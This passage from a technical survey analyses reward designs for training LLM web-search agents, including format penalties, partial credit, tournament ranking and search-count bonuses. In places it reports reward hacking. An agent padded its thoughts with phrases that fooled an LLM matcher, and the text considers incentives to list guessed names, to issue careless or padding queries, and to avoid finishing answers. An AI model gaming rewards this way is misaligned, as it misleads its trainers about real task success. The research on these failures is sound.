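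WebSailor-V2's penalty for malformed output is hard to reconcile with the Tongyi team's reason for dropping the format term. Like Xu and colleagues' penalty for missing answers, it has the same effect as a bonus for the other rollouts. WebSailor-V2 therefore effectively has a format term, even though it also begins with a cold start. Format collapse is evidence against relying on the cold start alone, because a model can lose a format it once knew.

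The two positions are compatible if exclusion removes most of the pressure that damages the format. In that case, Tongyi DeepResearch may have needed nothing more, especially after its extra pre-training. Its training curves give this some support, since reward rose steadily and entropy, which measures how varied the model's choices are, levelled off after a brief rise. But the team also kept replacing questions that had become too easy, so the stability cannot be attributed to the reward alone.

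WebSailor-V2's penalty affects hard questions differently from WebDancer's format term. WebSailor-V2 does not use dynamic sampling, so a group with no correct answer stays in the batch. Suppose one of four wrong rollouts is malformed and gets a reward of −*c*, while the other three get 0. The malformed rollout's advantage is −0.75*c*, and each of the others has an advantage of +0.25*c*. These advantages scale with *c*, whereas dividing by the standard deviation would have made them −1.73 and +0.58 however small *c* was. The paper does not give the size of the penalty, so readers cannot tell how strongly these groups train the model on format alone.

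Read literally, WebSailor-V2's rule is also harsher than WebDancer's. It assigns a negative reward to any rollout that contains an invalid tool call, while WebDancer gives 0.9 to a correct answer reached despite one. The model is allowed up to 100 tool calls, and since the advantage applies to the whole rollout, one bad call also lowers the probability of all the good ones. The model therefore learns the correct format only from the average over many rollouts.

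Excluding unfinished rollouts can also discourage agents from answering. In a group with some correct answers, a wrong answer gets a negative advantage, while an unfinished rollout gets no training signal. An agent that is unlikely to be right is therefore safer not finishing. Xu and colleagues saw a similar incentive in their F1 runs and corrected it by penalizing missing answers, the opposite of what Alibaba did. Their agents were much smaller and usually needed only one or two searches, so a missing answer was less likely to mean that a promising search had been cut short. None of Alibaba's papers plots the share of excluded rollouts over time, which would show whether its agents drifted towards overrunning.

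In an indirectly related experiment, the Tongyi team trained versions of the model with context limits of 32,000, 48,000 and 64,000 tokens, using questions chosen to be moderately hard for the 64,000-token version. Reward rose for all three. Responses grew longer at 64,000 tokens, stayed level at 48,000 and became shorter at 32,000. The team attributes the shortening to zero rewards on questions whose solutions did not fit within the limit.

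If those rollouts were excluded from the loss, however, their zero rewards could not have directly pushed the model away from long attempts. The pressure against long attempts must have come from reinforcing only solutions that fitted within 32,000 tokens, since no others could earn a reward. In this case at least, excluding unfinished rollouts did not lead to ever-longer ones.

### A test of the explanation outside Alibaba

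The best evidence that negative advantages cause this kind of collapse comes from *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, by Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) at East China Normal University and Tencent. They trained three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The reward was F1 multiplied by a format check, and each agent could search at most four times.

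The researchers first measured how often training penalizes good search steps. They counted a step as likely correct if every document it retrieved had also appeared in a successful rollout on the same question. By this measure, 43.97% of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's penalized search steps were likely correct. The problem was worse in early rounds, where the model has more chances to go wrong after a good search. When the researchers read 100 steps that met the criterion, they judged 89 helpful, so the measure is reasonably sound.

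The study also documents the collapse that the Alibaba papers only mention. In the collapsing runs, the models first wrote a mixture of letters and stray symbols, then repeated single words or fragments, often the marker that opens a block of reasoning. Negative advantages outweighed positive ones for almost all of training. Entropy rose as the text became garbled and fell once it turned repetitive, so falling entropy did not indicate recovery.

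Wu, Xie and colleagues defined a collapse as five consecutive steps with the reward below 80% of its peak. Standard GRPO training of the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at step 58 of 205. SimpleTIR, an existing method that discards any rollout with a turn containing neither a valid tool call nor an answer, is the study's closest match to Alibaba's exclusion rule. It delayed the collapse only to step 65. On the other two models, it delayed the collapse from step 292 to step 310 of 410 and from step 40 to step 54 of 205.

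Their own method, CalibAdv, makes three changes. It supplies the opening reasoning marker as part of the prompt, so that the marker no longer receives conflicting pushes from good and bad rollouts. It shrinks the negative advantage of a search step in proportion to the share of its documents that successful rollouts also found:

$$\tilde{A}_s = A_s\,(1 - c_s)$$

If two of a step's three documents appear in successful rollouts, *c<sub>s</sub>* is 2/3 and the step keeps a third of its penalty. Finally, the method scales up the positive advantages on the final answer until they match the negative ones in total size. With all three changes, none of the three models collapsed.

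On the 7-billion-parameter model, average F1 over seven question sets rose from 49.2 under standard GRPO to 52.6 with the first change, 56.3 with the second and 56.7 with the third. The baseline score comes from a checkpoint saved before the collapse, so part of the gain comes from being able to train for longer. The third change hardly affected accuracy but cut the share of nearly nonsensical outputs from 6.7% to zero.

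A cruder version, which halves every negative advantage on search steps without checking which steps were good, still scored 55.1, compared with 56.7 for the original. Most of the benefit may therefore come from penalizing failures less, and a smaller part from identifying the good steps.

The researchers also varied the balance directly, so their evidence is more than correlational. On the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, giving positive advantages less weight than negative ones led to collapse. Giving positive advantages more weight kept training stable but lowered the best score the model reached, which suggests that the model does learn from failures. Adding a penalty for straying from the starting model, as Search-R1 does, did not prevent the collapse.

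These results fit Alibaba's account of what went wrong, but they cast some doubt on whether exclusion is enough to fix it. The settings differ in ways that favor Alibaba. Its models were larger and began from a cold start, while Wu, Xie and colleagues don't describe one. Their agents were limited to four searches, so they would also have had fewer of the very long failures that exclusion removes. The finding that good steps get punished probably carries over, since Alibaba's recipes don't protect the good searches in a rollout that ends with a wrong answer. WebSailor's ambiguous questions would add to the problem, because some answers marked wrong are correct.

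### What reinforcement learning added

The WebSailor-V2 paper reports scores on five benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning. BrowseComp-EN is the English version of BrowseComp, and BrowseComp-ZH is its Chinese counterpart. xbench-DeepSearch tests multi-step search, GAIA is a general test for assistants, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of difficult academic questions.

| Benchmark | After cold start | After reinforcement learning | Gain |
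|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-EN | 24.4 | 35.3 | 10.9 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 28.3 | 44.1 | 15.8 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 61.7 | 73.7 | 12.0 |
| GAIA | 66.0 | 74.1 | 8.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 23.9 | 30.6 | 6.7 |

These are large gains for a stage that rewards little besides a correct final answer. Li and colleagues also measured how often the agent solved a question at least once in three attempts. This rate rose by only about 3 points on xbench-DeepSearch and GAIA, so reinforcement learning there mainly made the agent more reliable on questions it could already solve. On the two BrowseComp tests it rose by 7.5 and 12.2 points, which they take as a sign that the agent could now solve problems it couldn't before.

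That inference is weaker than it looks. If an agent's chance of solving a question rises from 10% to 20% per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in three attempts rises from 27% to 49%, even though it could already solve the question. Distinguishing new ability from greater reliability would take many more than three attempts per question.

WebSailor-V2 also did well on DeepResearch Bench, which grades full reports, although its reward covers only short answers. It scored 47.7 in the conference paper, behind only Google's Gemini-2.5-pro deep-research agent at 49.7. The preprint gives 48.9, and neither version explains the difference. Shao and colleagues found that other agents trained on short answers transferred poorly to reports, so this result is an exception. But it does not show that reinforcement learning on short answers improved the model's reports, because there is no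 score for the model after the cold start alone.

The single-agent BrowseComp-EN score of each system's strongest model rose from 3.8 for WebDancer to 12.0 for WebSailor, 35.3 for WebSailor-V2 and 43.4 for Tongyi DeepResearch. Tongyi DeepResearch reached 58.3 when it combined several agents working in parallel. Little of the improvement across systems can be credited to the reward, because almost everything else changed too. WebSailor was limited to 32,000 tokens and 30 tool calls, while WebSailor-V2 had 128,000 tokens and 100 calls. WebSailor-V2 scores only about 16 when limited to 32,000 tokens, though it is much smaller than the 72-billion-parameter WebSailor that scored 12.0.

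Both later teams concluded that good data and a stable environment matter more than the choice of algorithm. The WebSailor-V2 team supports this with an experiment in which training directly on the BrowseComp test questions gave much worse results than training on synthetic ones. They suspect that BrowseComp's human-written questions were too few and too inconsistent to learn from. No one at Alibaba has published a run that changes only the reward, so the effect of the format term remains unmeasured.

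## Alibaba's later rewards: credit for near misses and ranking of reports

After Tongyi DeepResearch's right-or-wrong reward, the same laboratory published three finer-grained ones. E-GRPO and WebLeaper, both from October 2025, give partial credit for facts an agent finds along the way. ArenaRL, from January 2026, ranks whole reports against one another. All three mainly aim to strengthen a weak training signal. Only E-GRPO reports a reward hack. It appeared in an early version of the method, and a stricter matching rule removed it.

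### Partial credit for a wrong answer

Generators of synthetic questions, such as WebSailor's, start from a set of connected entities (people, places, works, organizations) and hide them behind vague descriptions. Training recipes normally keep only the question and answer and discard the list of entities. *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-Grained Search Agent Supervision* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the list and uses it to grade wrong answers.

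In one of Alibaba's examples, the question is who directed the 1997 film starring the actor who won an Oscar for The Revenant. An agent that identifies Leonardo DiCaprio and Titanic but names the wrong director gets two of the three steps right. A right-or-wrong reward gives it zero, the same as an agent that never identified the actor.

E-GRPO, short for entity-aware GRPO, computes an entity match rate for each rollout. This is the share of the question's entities whose full names appear in the agent's thoughts. Dividing it by the highest rate in the group gives a normalized rate γ̂ between 0 and 1, and the reward is

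$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0.3\,\hat{\gamma}_i & \text{if it is wrong} \\ 0 & \text{if the rollout is malformed or too long} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a question has four entities and the group contains one correct rollout and three wrong ones:

| Rollout | Entities named | GRPO reward | GRPO advantage | E-GRPO reward | E-GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.70 |
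| Wrong | 3 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.225 | −0.25 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.075 | −0.63 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.82 |

The near miss still gets a negative advantage, but less than half the size. This reduces the penalty on good searches in a rollout that ends with a wrong answer.

If all four rollouts fail, plain GRPO provides no training signal. Under E-GRPO, normalized entity match rates of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 give advantages of +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. The weight of 0.3 cancels out, as a format weight does when every answer is wrong. Because the rates are normalized against the best rollout, that rollout gets the full 0.3 even if it named only one entity out of ten. E-GRPO therefore trains the agent at full strength to name entities on questions it always fails.

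A near miss can get a positive advantage even when another rollout succeeds. In Zhao and colleagues' groups of eight, if one rollout is correct, one is wrong but names every entity, and six name none, the near miss gets an advantage of +0.41, so training also makes its wrong answer more likely. Overlong rollouts add to this effect because E-GRPO leaves them out of the loss but counts their zero rewards in the group's mean. *Chaining the Evidence* warns that partial credit for wrong rollouts can mislead training, and its rerun of E-GRPO gave mixed results against plain GRPO.

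### Evidence that the entities matter

To check that entity matching tracks accuracy, Zhao and colleagues sampled questions from the training set of the 7-billion-parameter WebSailor agent and ran the agent eight times on each. Correct rollouts had a higher average match rate than wrong ones on 1,939 questions, and a lower one on 487. Most correct rollouts had a normalized match rate near 1. Many wrong rollouts had a rate of 0, but others were spread through the middle and upper range, and the team interprets these as near misses.

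The correlation is strong, but a high match rate may partly be a consequence of success. In a successful rollout printed in the paper, the agent's last thought goes back over the question and attaches a name to every clue. An agent that has found the answer can easily write such a recap.

The comparison with plain GRPO is a better test because both methods had the same cold start and used the same 1,000 or so questions.

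| Benchmark | 7B, GRPO | 7B, E-GRPO | 30B, GRPO | 30B, E-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 33.0 | 36.9 | 47.6 | 48.5 |
| BrowseComp | 6.3 | 9.3 | 12.3 | 12.9 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 17.5 | 18.1 | 25.7 | 26.4 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 40.7 | 42.0 | 45.3 | 46.7 |

E-GRPO scores higher in all eight comparisons, by an average of 2.2 points with the smaller model and 0.9 with the larger. The larger model's gains are slight, since 0.9 points on the 103-question GAIA subset is about one question. On seven easier question sets, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a Wikipedia corpus averaged 64.2 with E-GRPO and 61.4 with GRPO.

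GRPO and E-GRPO differ most clearly in the share of GAIA questions that the 7-billion-parameter agent solved at least once in three attempts. That share was 44.7% after the cold start and stayed there after GRPO, but E-GRPO raised it to 51.5%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gain to exploration, because their reward encourages promising paths that have not yet produced a right answer.

### Naming an entity without using it

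The matching rule counts an entity even if the agent didn't find it in a source or use it. One of the printed failures shows how this could matter. The question describes the polar explorer Karl Weyprecht, and its entities are the ship Tegetthoff, the International Polar Year and the Royal Geographical Society's Founder's Medal. The agent, trained with plain GRPO, wrongly answered Julius von Payer. Before opening von Payer's page, it wrote that it would look there for honours such as the Founder's Medal or the Patron's Medal. That mention counts as a match because it contains the exact string. The agent also named the ship, so it matched two of the three entities. E-GRPO would have given it a reward of 0.2 if another rollout in its group had named all three.

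Zhao and colleagues ignore retrieved text when matching entities. Search results often contain a key entity that the agent then overlooks, and counting those gave too many wrong rollouts a high match rate. The hack mentioned above arose in early experiments that used a language model for matching. The agent learned to pad its thoughts with wordy, relevant-sounding phrases that earned credit despite containing none of the entities. Using exact string matching instead prevented this.

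E-GRPO's reward, like MaskSearch's recall-only reward, has no penalty for wrong guesses, so it does not stop an agent from listing plausible names in the hope that some match. The E-GRPO experiments do not directly measure this guessing, for example by reporting the share of matched entities that never appeared in a search result.

Indirect evidence about speculative naming is fairly reassuring. Match rate and accuracy rose together during training, and the E-GRPO agent made fewer tool calls than the GRPO agent. The incentive is also limited, since a wrong answer receives at most 0.3 and a correct one receives 1 whatever it names. However, raising the bonus weight from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered scores on most benchmarks. The team suspects that the larger bonus distracted the agent from answering correctly, and speculative naming would be one form of that distraction.

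Two later designs require evidence from a source. *Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) credits an entity named in a thought only if it had already appeared in a search result, and only the first time. The credit halves with each link between the entity and the answer in a graph built with the question. The method also multiplies this credit by the size of the rollout's ordinary advantage, so the credit is zero when every rollout in a group gets the same outcome reward. It therefore loses the signal from all-wrong groups, which E-GRPO was partly designed to provide. *EG-GRPO* (2026), a separate method from E-GRPO, credits each required piece of evidence once, at the first citation that supports it.

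Exact matching misses abbreviations and alternative spellings. Zhao and colleagues tried a version in which a language model wrote five to ten variants of each entity before training and a program then searched for any of them. The 30-billion-parameter agent gained 0.3 to 0.7 points on three benchmarks and nothing on BrowseComp.

### WebLeaper: questions with dozens of answers

*WebLeaper* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) includes a precision term in its reward, the obvious defence against listing names. The paper builds questions from Wikipedia tables so that a full answer requires many entities, often more than 100. One question asks for every winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature between 1980 and 1990, with country, year and gender. Partial credit is nearly essential for such questions because an all-or-nothing reward would almost never be earned.

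They define two measures. If *R* is the set of required entities, *O* the set the agent obtained and *T* the number of steps, the information-seeking rate and information-seeking efficiency are

$$\text{ISR} = \frac{|R \cap O|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{ISE} = \frac{|R|}{T}$$

An agent that finds 30 of 40 required entities in 20 steps has a rate of 0.75 and an efficiency of 2. The efficiency formula divides the number of entities required, not the number found, by the number of steps, so an agent that gave up after two steps would score 20. The formula gives entities found per step only if the agent found them all. When filtering cold-start examples, Tao and colleagues avoid this problem by also setting a minimum rate and counting the target entities found on opened pages.

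Their introduction describes both measures as part of the reinforcement learning reward, but the reward formula has no step count. It is a softened F1 over entities:

$$R = (1+\omega^2)\,\frac{P \cdot R_c}{\omega^2 P + R_c}$$

Recall *R<sub>c</sub>* is the average score of the required entities, each scored from 0 to 1 by how closely it matches the best obtained entity. Precision *P* is the average score of the obtained entities, each matched against the required ones in the same way. A value of ω above 1 favours recall, though the paper does not give the value used. The matching method depends on the type of entity, so names might need a near-exact match, while a language model might judge more abstract concepts. This lets "USA" match "United States" without requiring one judge to check a list of 100 items at once.

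Tao and colleagues added precision to the reward because an agent could otherwise score well by retrieving many irrelevant entities. They anticipated this hack and do not report seeing it. With ω at 1 and ten required entities, an agent that retrieves 100 entities, including all ten required ones, scores 0.18, while an agent that retrieves ten entities, including eight required ones, scores 0.8.

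The score also depends on the stored list being right. One example question asks for authors from William Golding's country who won both the Nobel and the Booker, but the listed answers include J. M. Coetzee, who was born in South Africa and became an Australian citizen. An agent that correctly left Coetzee out would lose recall. The team acknowledges that its lists may be slightly too long or too short.

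The reward is hybrid because only about 500 questions use this formula. The other questions come from existing training sets and keep their original rewards, which are often right-or-wrong. The table compares the agent before and after reinforcement learning. WideSearch is a benchmark where agents must compile complete tables of information.

| Measure | After cold start | After reinforcement learning |
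|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 37.8 | 38.8 |
| GAIA | 69.9 | 73.2 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 69.0 | 72.0 |
| WideSearch, tables fully correct | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| WideSearch, F1 over rows | 23.0 | 31.0 |

The largest gain is in F1 over rows, one of the measures most similar to the reward. No run used a right-or-wrong reward on the same questions, so the effect of partial credit is unknown. Training stopped at 135 steps, while reward was still rising, because the team had used up its web access.

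WebLeaper agents also took fewer steps than agents trained only on WebSailor-V2 data. Since step count is not part of the reward, the new questions and the filtering of examples are more likely causes.

### When a judge scores every report alike

E-GRPO and WebLeaper both need a stored list of correct entities, which open-ended reports lack. The usual substitute is a judge that scores each report separately. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this signal weakens as training succeeds, a problem it calls discriminative collapse. The policy's reports become more alike, the judge gives nearly all of them between 0.8 and 0.9, and random variation in the scores hides the remaining differences.

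For one example query, the scores within a group had a standard deviation of about 0.03. When the judge scored the same rollouts repeatedly, its scores for a single rollout varied by about 0.02. The group's standard deviation comes from one round of scoring, so it includes this noise, which on these numbers accounts for roughly 44% of the variance within the group (0.02² divided by 0.03²).

GRPO then amplifies the noise by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When that is 0.03, a chance gain of 0.02 in reward adds 0.67 to the advantage. Dropping the division, as Tongyi DeepResearch had done, would reduce the influence of groups with such small spreads, but it would not separate signal from noise within them.

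### Ranking by tournament

ArenaRL replaces the scores with ranks. The judge reads two rollouts together, including their thoughts and tool calls, and scores both against a fixed set of criteria, unlike the question-specific rubrics of DR Tulu. It does this twice with the order swapped, because judges tend to favour a position. Comparing every pair in a group of *N* takes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 comparisons, which becomes expensive, so the team looked for a cheaper tournament. The one they chose works like this for a group of eight:

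1. The policy writes one rollout by always choosing its most likely next token. This is the anchor. It samples the other seven with more randomness.
2. The judge compares each of the seven with the anchor, and the scores set the seeding. This takes seven comparisons.
3. The top seed meets the bottom seed, the second meets the seventh, and so on. Losers drop out, and a winner emerges after another seven comparisons.
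4. Rollouts that survive longer rank higher, with accumulated scores breaking ties. The reward falls in equal steps from 1 for first place to 0 for last.

After standardization, the top four advantages are always +1.53, +1.09, +0.65 and +0.22, and the bottom four are the same values with negative signs. Seeding keeps the strongest rollouts from eliminating each other early.

Zhang and colleagues compared this design with four others on Open-Travel, their own benchmark of travel-planning requests. The Swiss system pairs rollouts with equal records for a fixed number of rounds. Double elimination removes a rollout after two losses. The win rate is the share of comparisons, excluding ties, in which a judge prefers the agent's output to a stored output from a strong closed model.

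| Tournament | Comparisons for 8 rollouts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor comparisons only | 7 | 27.8 |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3 |
| Double elimination, random start | 14 | 30.2 |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5 |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9 |

The seeded tournament nearly matched the results of comparing every pair of rollouts, and with 16 rollouts it needs 30 comparisons instead of 120. The win rate rose to 41.8%.

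Ranks cannot bunch together as scores do, but ranking does not remove the judge's noise. If eight reports are equally good, the tournament still puts one first and one last, and the update is as large as it would be if they differed in quality. The method therefore relies on the judge being more consistent when it compares reports than when it scores them. The team cites earlier work to support this assumption but does not repeat its noise measurement for the pairwise judge.

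They also leave out a simple alternative, which is to score each report several times and average the scores. Each comparison takes two calls to the judge, so a 16-rollout tournament takes 60 calls. That is enough to score each report almost four times, and averaging would roughly halve the random error, though it would not remove a consistent bias.

### What the ranking results establish

The main comparison sets ArenaRL against the cold start, GRPO and a GRPO variant called GSPO. Open-DeepResearch is the team's set of 100 research tasks, and its win rate covers only tasks where the agent produced a valid answer.

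| Method | Open-Travel win rate | Open-DeepResearch win rate | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 16.4 | 16.7 | 32% |
| GRPO | 16.4 | 25.2 | 17% |
| GSPO | 17.2 | 25.2 | 21% |
| ArenaRL | 41.8 | 64.3 | 99% |

The gaps are very large, but discriminative collapse does not easily explain the last column. Agents failed to produce valid answers mostly because they ran out of context, and any judge should be able to tell a finished report from no report. If unfinished rollouts scored zero, most groups would have had a reward spread much wider than 0.03 at the start of training. The paper does not describe how the GRPO and GSPO runs treated unfinished rollouts.

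ArenaRL's judge received the search process and marked down redundant tool calls, while the judge for GRPO and GSPO received only the answer. This difference alone could explain why the ArenaRL agent learned to finish within its context. The experiment changed both the form of the reward and what the judge received, so it cannot separate their effects.

The context problem is less of a concern for the writing results because those tasks involved no long searches, although the judge still read the model's reasoning only in the ArenaRL runs. On three public writing benchmarks, ArenaRL averaged 80.3, compared with 73.6 for GRPO and 73.0 for GSPO. This gap of about seven points is probably a better indication of what ranking contributes than the gap of nearly forty on research tasks.

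Judge bias is also a concern because Qwen3-Max judged both the training comparisons and the agent tests. Claude 4 Sonnet also judged the agent tests, and the published scores average the two judges' scores. Human verdicts agreed with the models' verdicts 73.9% of the time, which makes it unlikely that ArenaRL merely learned one judge's preferences.

A high rank also doesn't guarantee that a report is correct. Zhang and colleagues present a hiking plan as an example of the trained agent's better planning. The user set a limit of 600 yuan per person. The plan gives a total of 460 to 610 yuan, but the costs it lists add up to between 560 and 860 yuan.

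## Fathom, SFR-DeepResearch and Kimi-Researcher: rewarding or penalizing the number of searches

Alibaba's partial-credit rewards depend on what the agent found, so they need a stored list of entities. A reward based on the number of searches needs only a count. Some recipes raise the reward for searching to discourage the agent from answering from memory, while others lower it to discourage the agent from searching long after it has stopped helping.

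Both failures occur in practice. In *SFR-DeepResearch*, Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues (2025) trained research agents at Salesforce from several base models. On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents built on Qwen-family models tended to answer many questions by reasoning alone, while the one built on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b called tools up to ten times as often. At the other extreme, MiroThinker, an open research agent, often needs several hundred rounds per question, according to Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *SlimSearcher*.

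A recipe can discourage answering from memory through its choice of questions. *Fathom-DeepResearch* (Singh, Singh and Moturi, 2025), from the Indian company Fractal, kept only synthetic questions that a strong model without search got wrong. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes tasks that are infeasible or much slower without a particular tool. The Search-R1 experiments described earlier instead subtracted 0.1 from the reward of any rollout with no search. Endless searching is harder to prevent, partly because its cause may lie outside the reward.

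### Runaway tool calls at Salesforce

The reward in SFR-DeepResearch does not count searches. For a short question, a judge gives 1 if the agent's answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. For a report, the judge scores it on criteria such as factuality, writing quality and citation quality, then ranks the valid reports within the group. The reward is a weighted sum of these scores and the ranking score, but the paper does not give the weights.

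When Nguyen and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter agent with a conventional advantage, tool calls rose rapidly while both the training reward and the score on Humanity's Last Exam fell. The agent had begun repeating the same call, which could not provide new information because the training system caches each result and returns it when the call is repeated.

They blame the same imbalance that may have affected Alibaba's agents, in which long rollouts dominate the loss. Their remedy is to divide the advantage by the number of steps, *T<sub>i</sub>*:

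$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)\cdot T_i}$$

Suppose two rollouts succeed in 5 steps each and two fail after 40 steps each. Normally, each step of a success gets an advantage of +1 and each step of a failure gets −1, for totals of +10 and −80 across the group. Dividing each advantage by the length of its rollout gives +0.2 and −0.025 per step, for totals of +2 and −2.

Long failed rollouts became more frequent even when they received negative rewards or length penalties, although a negative advantage should make a rollout less likely. One possible explanation is that the unnormalized loss also favours long successes. If one rollout succeeds in 5 steps and another in 40, the longer one gets eight times as much reinforcement. Another is that too many negative updates can damage the model until it repeats itself, as Wu, Xie and colleagues saw in their search agents. In either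 case, penalizing each search would not remove the imbalance.

With the division, tool use grew more moderately and performance improved. The evidence is a pair of training curves for one model. The recipe also drops truncated and malformed rollouts and keeps the ratio of successes to failures within a set range. Nguyen and colleagues found training unstable without these measures too.

A drawback of the division is that the agent can reduce the penalty on each step by taking more steps before it fails. Each step of a 40-step failure gets an eighth of the penalty that a step of a 5-step failure gets. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* removed a similar division by response length for this reason. At Salesforce, the dominance of long rollouts was evidently the more serious problem.

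### What Fathom's own runs showed

Singh and colleagues describe the same pattern in their introduction, citing the Salesforce paper. When only correctness is rewarded, tool use rises sharply during training, while training reward and validation performance deteriorate. They call this reward hacking, but the falling training reward suggests a collapse, since hacking would raise the reward.

Fathom trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on live web search with WebDancer's reward formula, which gives 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for format. Its curves track response length. Under GRPO, responses kept growing and reached an average of 9,000 tokens, and the paper attributes this growth to redundant tool calls. Under RAPO, Fathom's modified version of GRPO that drops solved questions and replays earlier successes, the average was 5,000.

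Accuracy was lower under GRPO but had not collapsed. The GRPO model scored 33.8% on WebWalkerQA, which tests finding information within websites, while the RAPO model scored 39.0%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the GRPO model scored 87.8% and the RAPO model 88.1%. Both runs used the same reward, so changing the algorithm was enough to stop the runaway growth.

### Labelling each call

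RAPO then led to the opposite problem in a second stage of training on harder questions, where response length levelled off below 6,000 tokens and accuracy improved only slightly. Singh and colleagues suspect that replaying old successes kept the agent close to them and stopped it from learning longer searches.

Their step-level reward addresses this by having GPT-4.1 label every tool call. A search is unique if it covers entities or facts the agent has not yet seen, and redundant if it closely resembles an earlier search. A page visit counts as exploration if the page is new, or as verification if the agent uses it to check an existing claim against another source. Only the first such check of each claim counts as verification, and later ones are redundant.

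Let Δ*<sub>S</sub>* be the number of unique searches minus redundant ones, Δ*<sub>Q</sub>* the same difference for page visits, ρ the share of all calls that are redundant, and *F* the format score. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0.1F + \max(1-\rho,\ 0.5) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0.1F + 0.2\min\!\left(1, \dfrac{\Delta_S}{8}\right) + 0.2\min\!\left(1, \dfrac{\Delta_Q}{16}\right) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

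A well-formed, correct rollout in which 5 of 20 calls are redundant earns 0.85. A well-formed but wrong rollout with 6 unique searches, 2 redundant searches and 8 useful page visits earns 0.3. Wrong rollouts earn at most 0.5 and correct ones at least 0.5. Raising the thresholds of 8 and 16 lets the agent earn credit for longer searches, which is why the paper calls the reward steerable.

The labels measure novelty rather than usefulness. A correct rollout with ten calls, half of them redundant, earns 0.6. Adding ten distinct but pointless searches cuts the redundant share to a quarter and raises the reward to 0.85. A wrong rollout also gets credit for distinct searches, whatever they return. Exact repetition, the behaviour seen at Salesforce, earns much less. A wrong rollout that makes one search and repeats it thirty times loses about 0.73, because the formula sets no lower limit on Δ*<sub>S</sub>*.

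The credit for wrong answers matters most on questions the agent has never solved, where RAPO has no earlier success to replay. Dividing by the standard deviation, as in E-GRPO, turns small differences in partial credit among failed rollouts into full-size updates. The agent therefore learns to search more widely on these questions, which may help if it had been stopping too early.

The ablation compares the two rewards in the second stage, with RAPO in both runs. FRAMES questions combine several facts, and search results for Seal-0 questions are often contradictory.

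| Measure | Before second stage | Original reward | Step-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 88.1 | 88.2 | 90.0 |
| FRAMES | 57.2 | 58.2 | 64.8 |
| WebWalkerQA | 39.0 | 43.2 | 50.0 |
| Seal-0 | 19.8 | 21.6 | 22.5 |
| Average tokens | 5,000 | 5,500 | 14,500 |

The step-level reward raised accuracy by an average of 4 points over the original reward, and the agent wrote 2.6 times as many tokens. In this experiment, it got an agent to search more after its search length had stalled, although Singh and colleagues present it as a way to prevent runaway tool calls. They did not test it with plain GRPO, where the runaway growth had occurred. They also did not compare it with a simple bonus per search, which would show whether the step-level reward is worth the cost of having GPT-4.1 label every call.

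### Kimi-Researcher's discount for long successes

Moonshot AI wanted shorter searches. Kimi-Researcher's reward depends on the outcome, but in a correct rollout of *T* steps, step *i* receives

$$r\,\gamma^{\,T-i}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

The last step gets the full reward and earlier steps get less. Moonshot AI does not give the value of γ. With γ = 0.95, the first step would get 81% of the full reward in a successful 5-step run and 38% in a successful 20-step run. Early decisions that lead to a quick answer therefore get more reinforcement.

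Even with the discount, additional searches are worthwhile if they make success much more likely. Five additional steps multiply the first step's reward by 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 0.77. If the agent has a 50% chance of success without them, they are worth taking only if they raise that chance to about 65%.

Moonshot applies the discount only to correct rollouts. Discounting a negative reward would wrongly penalize the early steps of a long failure less than those of a short one. If failures earn zero, the restriction has no effect. Nguyen and colleagues also cite Moonshot as a precedent for removing invalid rollouts, such as truncated ones, from the training data.

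Kimi-Researcher still averages 23 steps per task, so the discount did not stop it from searching at length. Moonshot published no run without the discount. It also tested a system that removes unneeded documents from the agent's context, and the model trained with it used 30% more iterations and performed better. Moonshot evidently did not treat fewer searches as a goal in itself.

The company said in June 2025 that it planned to release the model's weights in the following months, but it did not. *LexiHorizon* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026) still lists Kimi-Researcher among proprietary systems whose models and training procedures are largely inaccessible.

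### DR Tulu's capped bonus

DR Tulu, which is trained to write reports, rewards searching directly. If *n* is the number of searches in a rollout, its search term is

$$r_{\text{search}} = \min\left(\frac{n}{3},\ 1\right)$$

One search scores 0.33, two score 0.67, and three or more score 1. Without this cap, the term would reward every additional search, even a useless one. If every rollout in a group makes at least three searches, the term adds the same amount to each and cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. The term can teach a model to start searching, but after that the rubric has to measure whether more searching improves the report.

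For this term, Shao and colleagues count valid, non-empty queries, regardless of what the searches achieve. "Non-empty" refers to the query, not its results. Three searches that find nothing score 1, as do three copies of the same query or three queries on an unrelated subject. The separate format score also gives 0.2 for making at least one valid query. The cap limits the gain from such padding, but issuing three careless queries is still the easiest way to earn the full amount.

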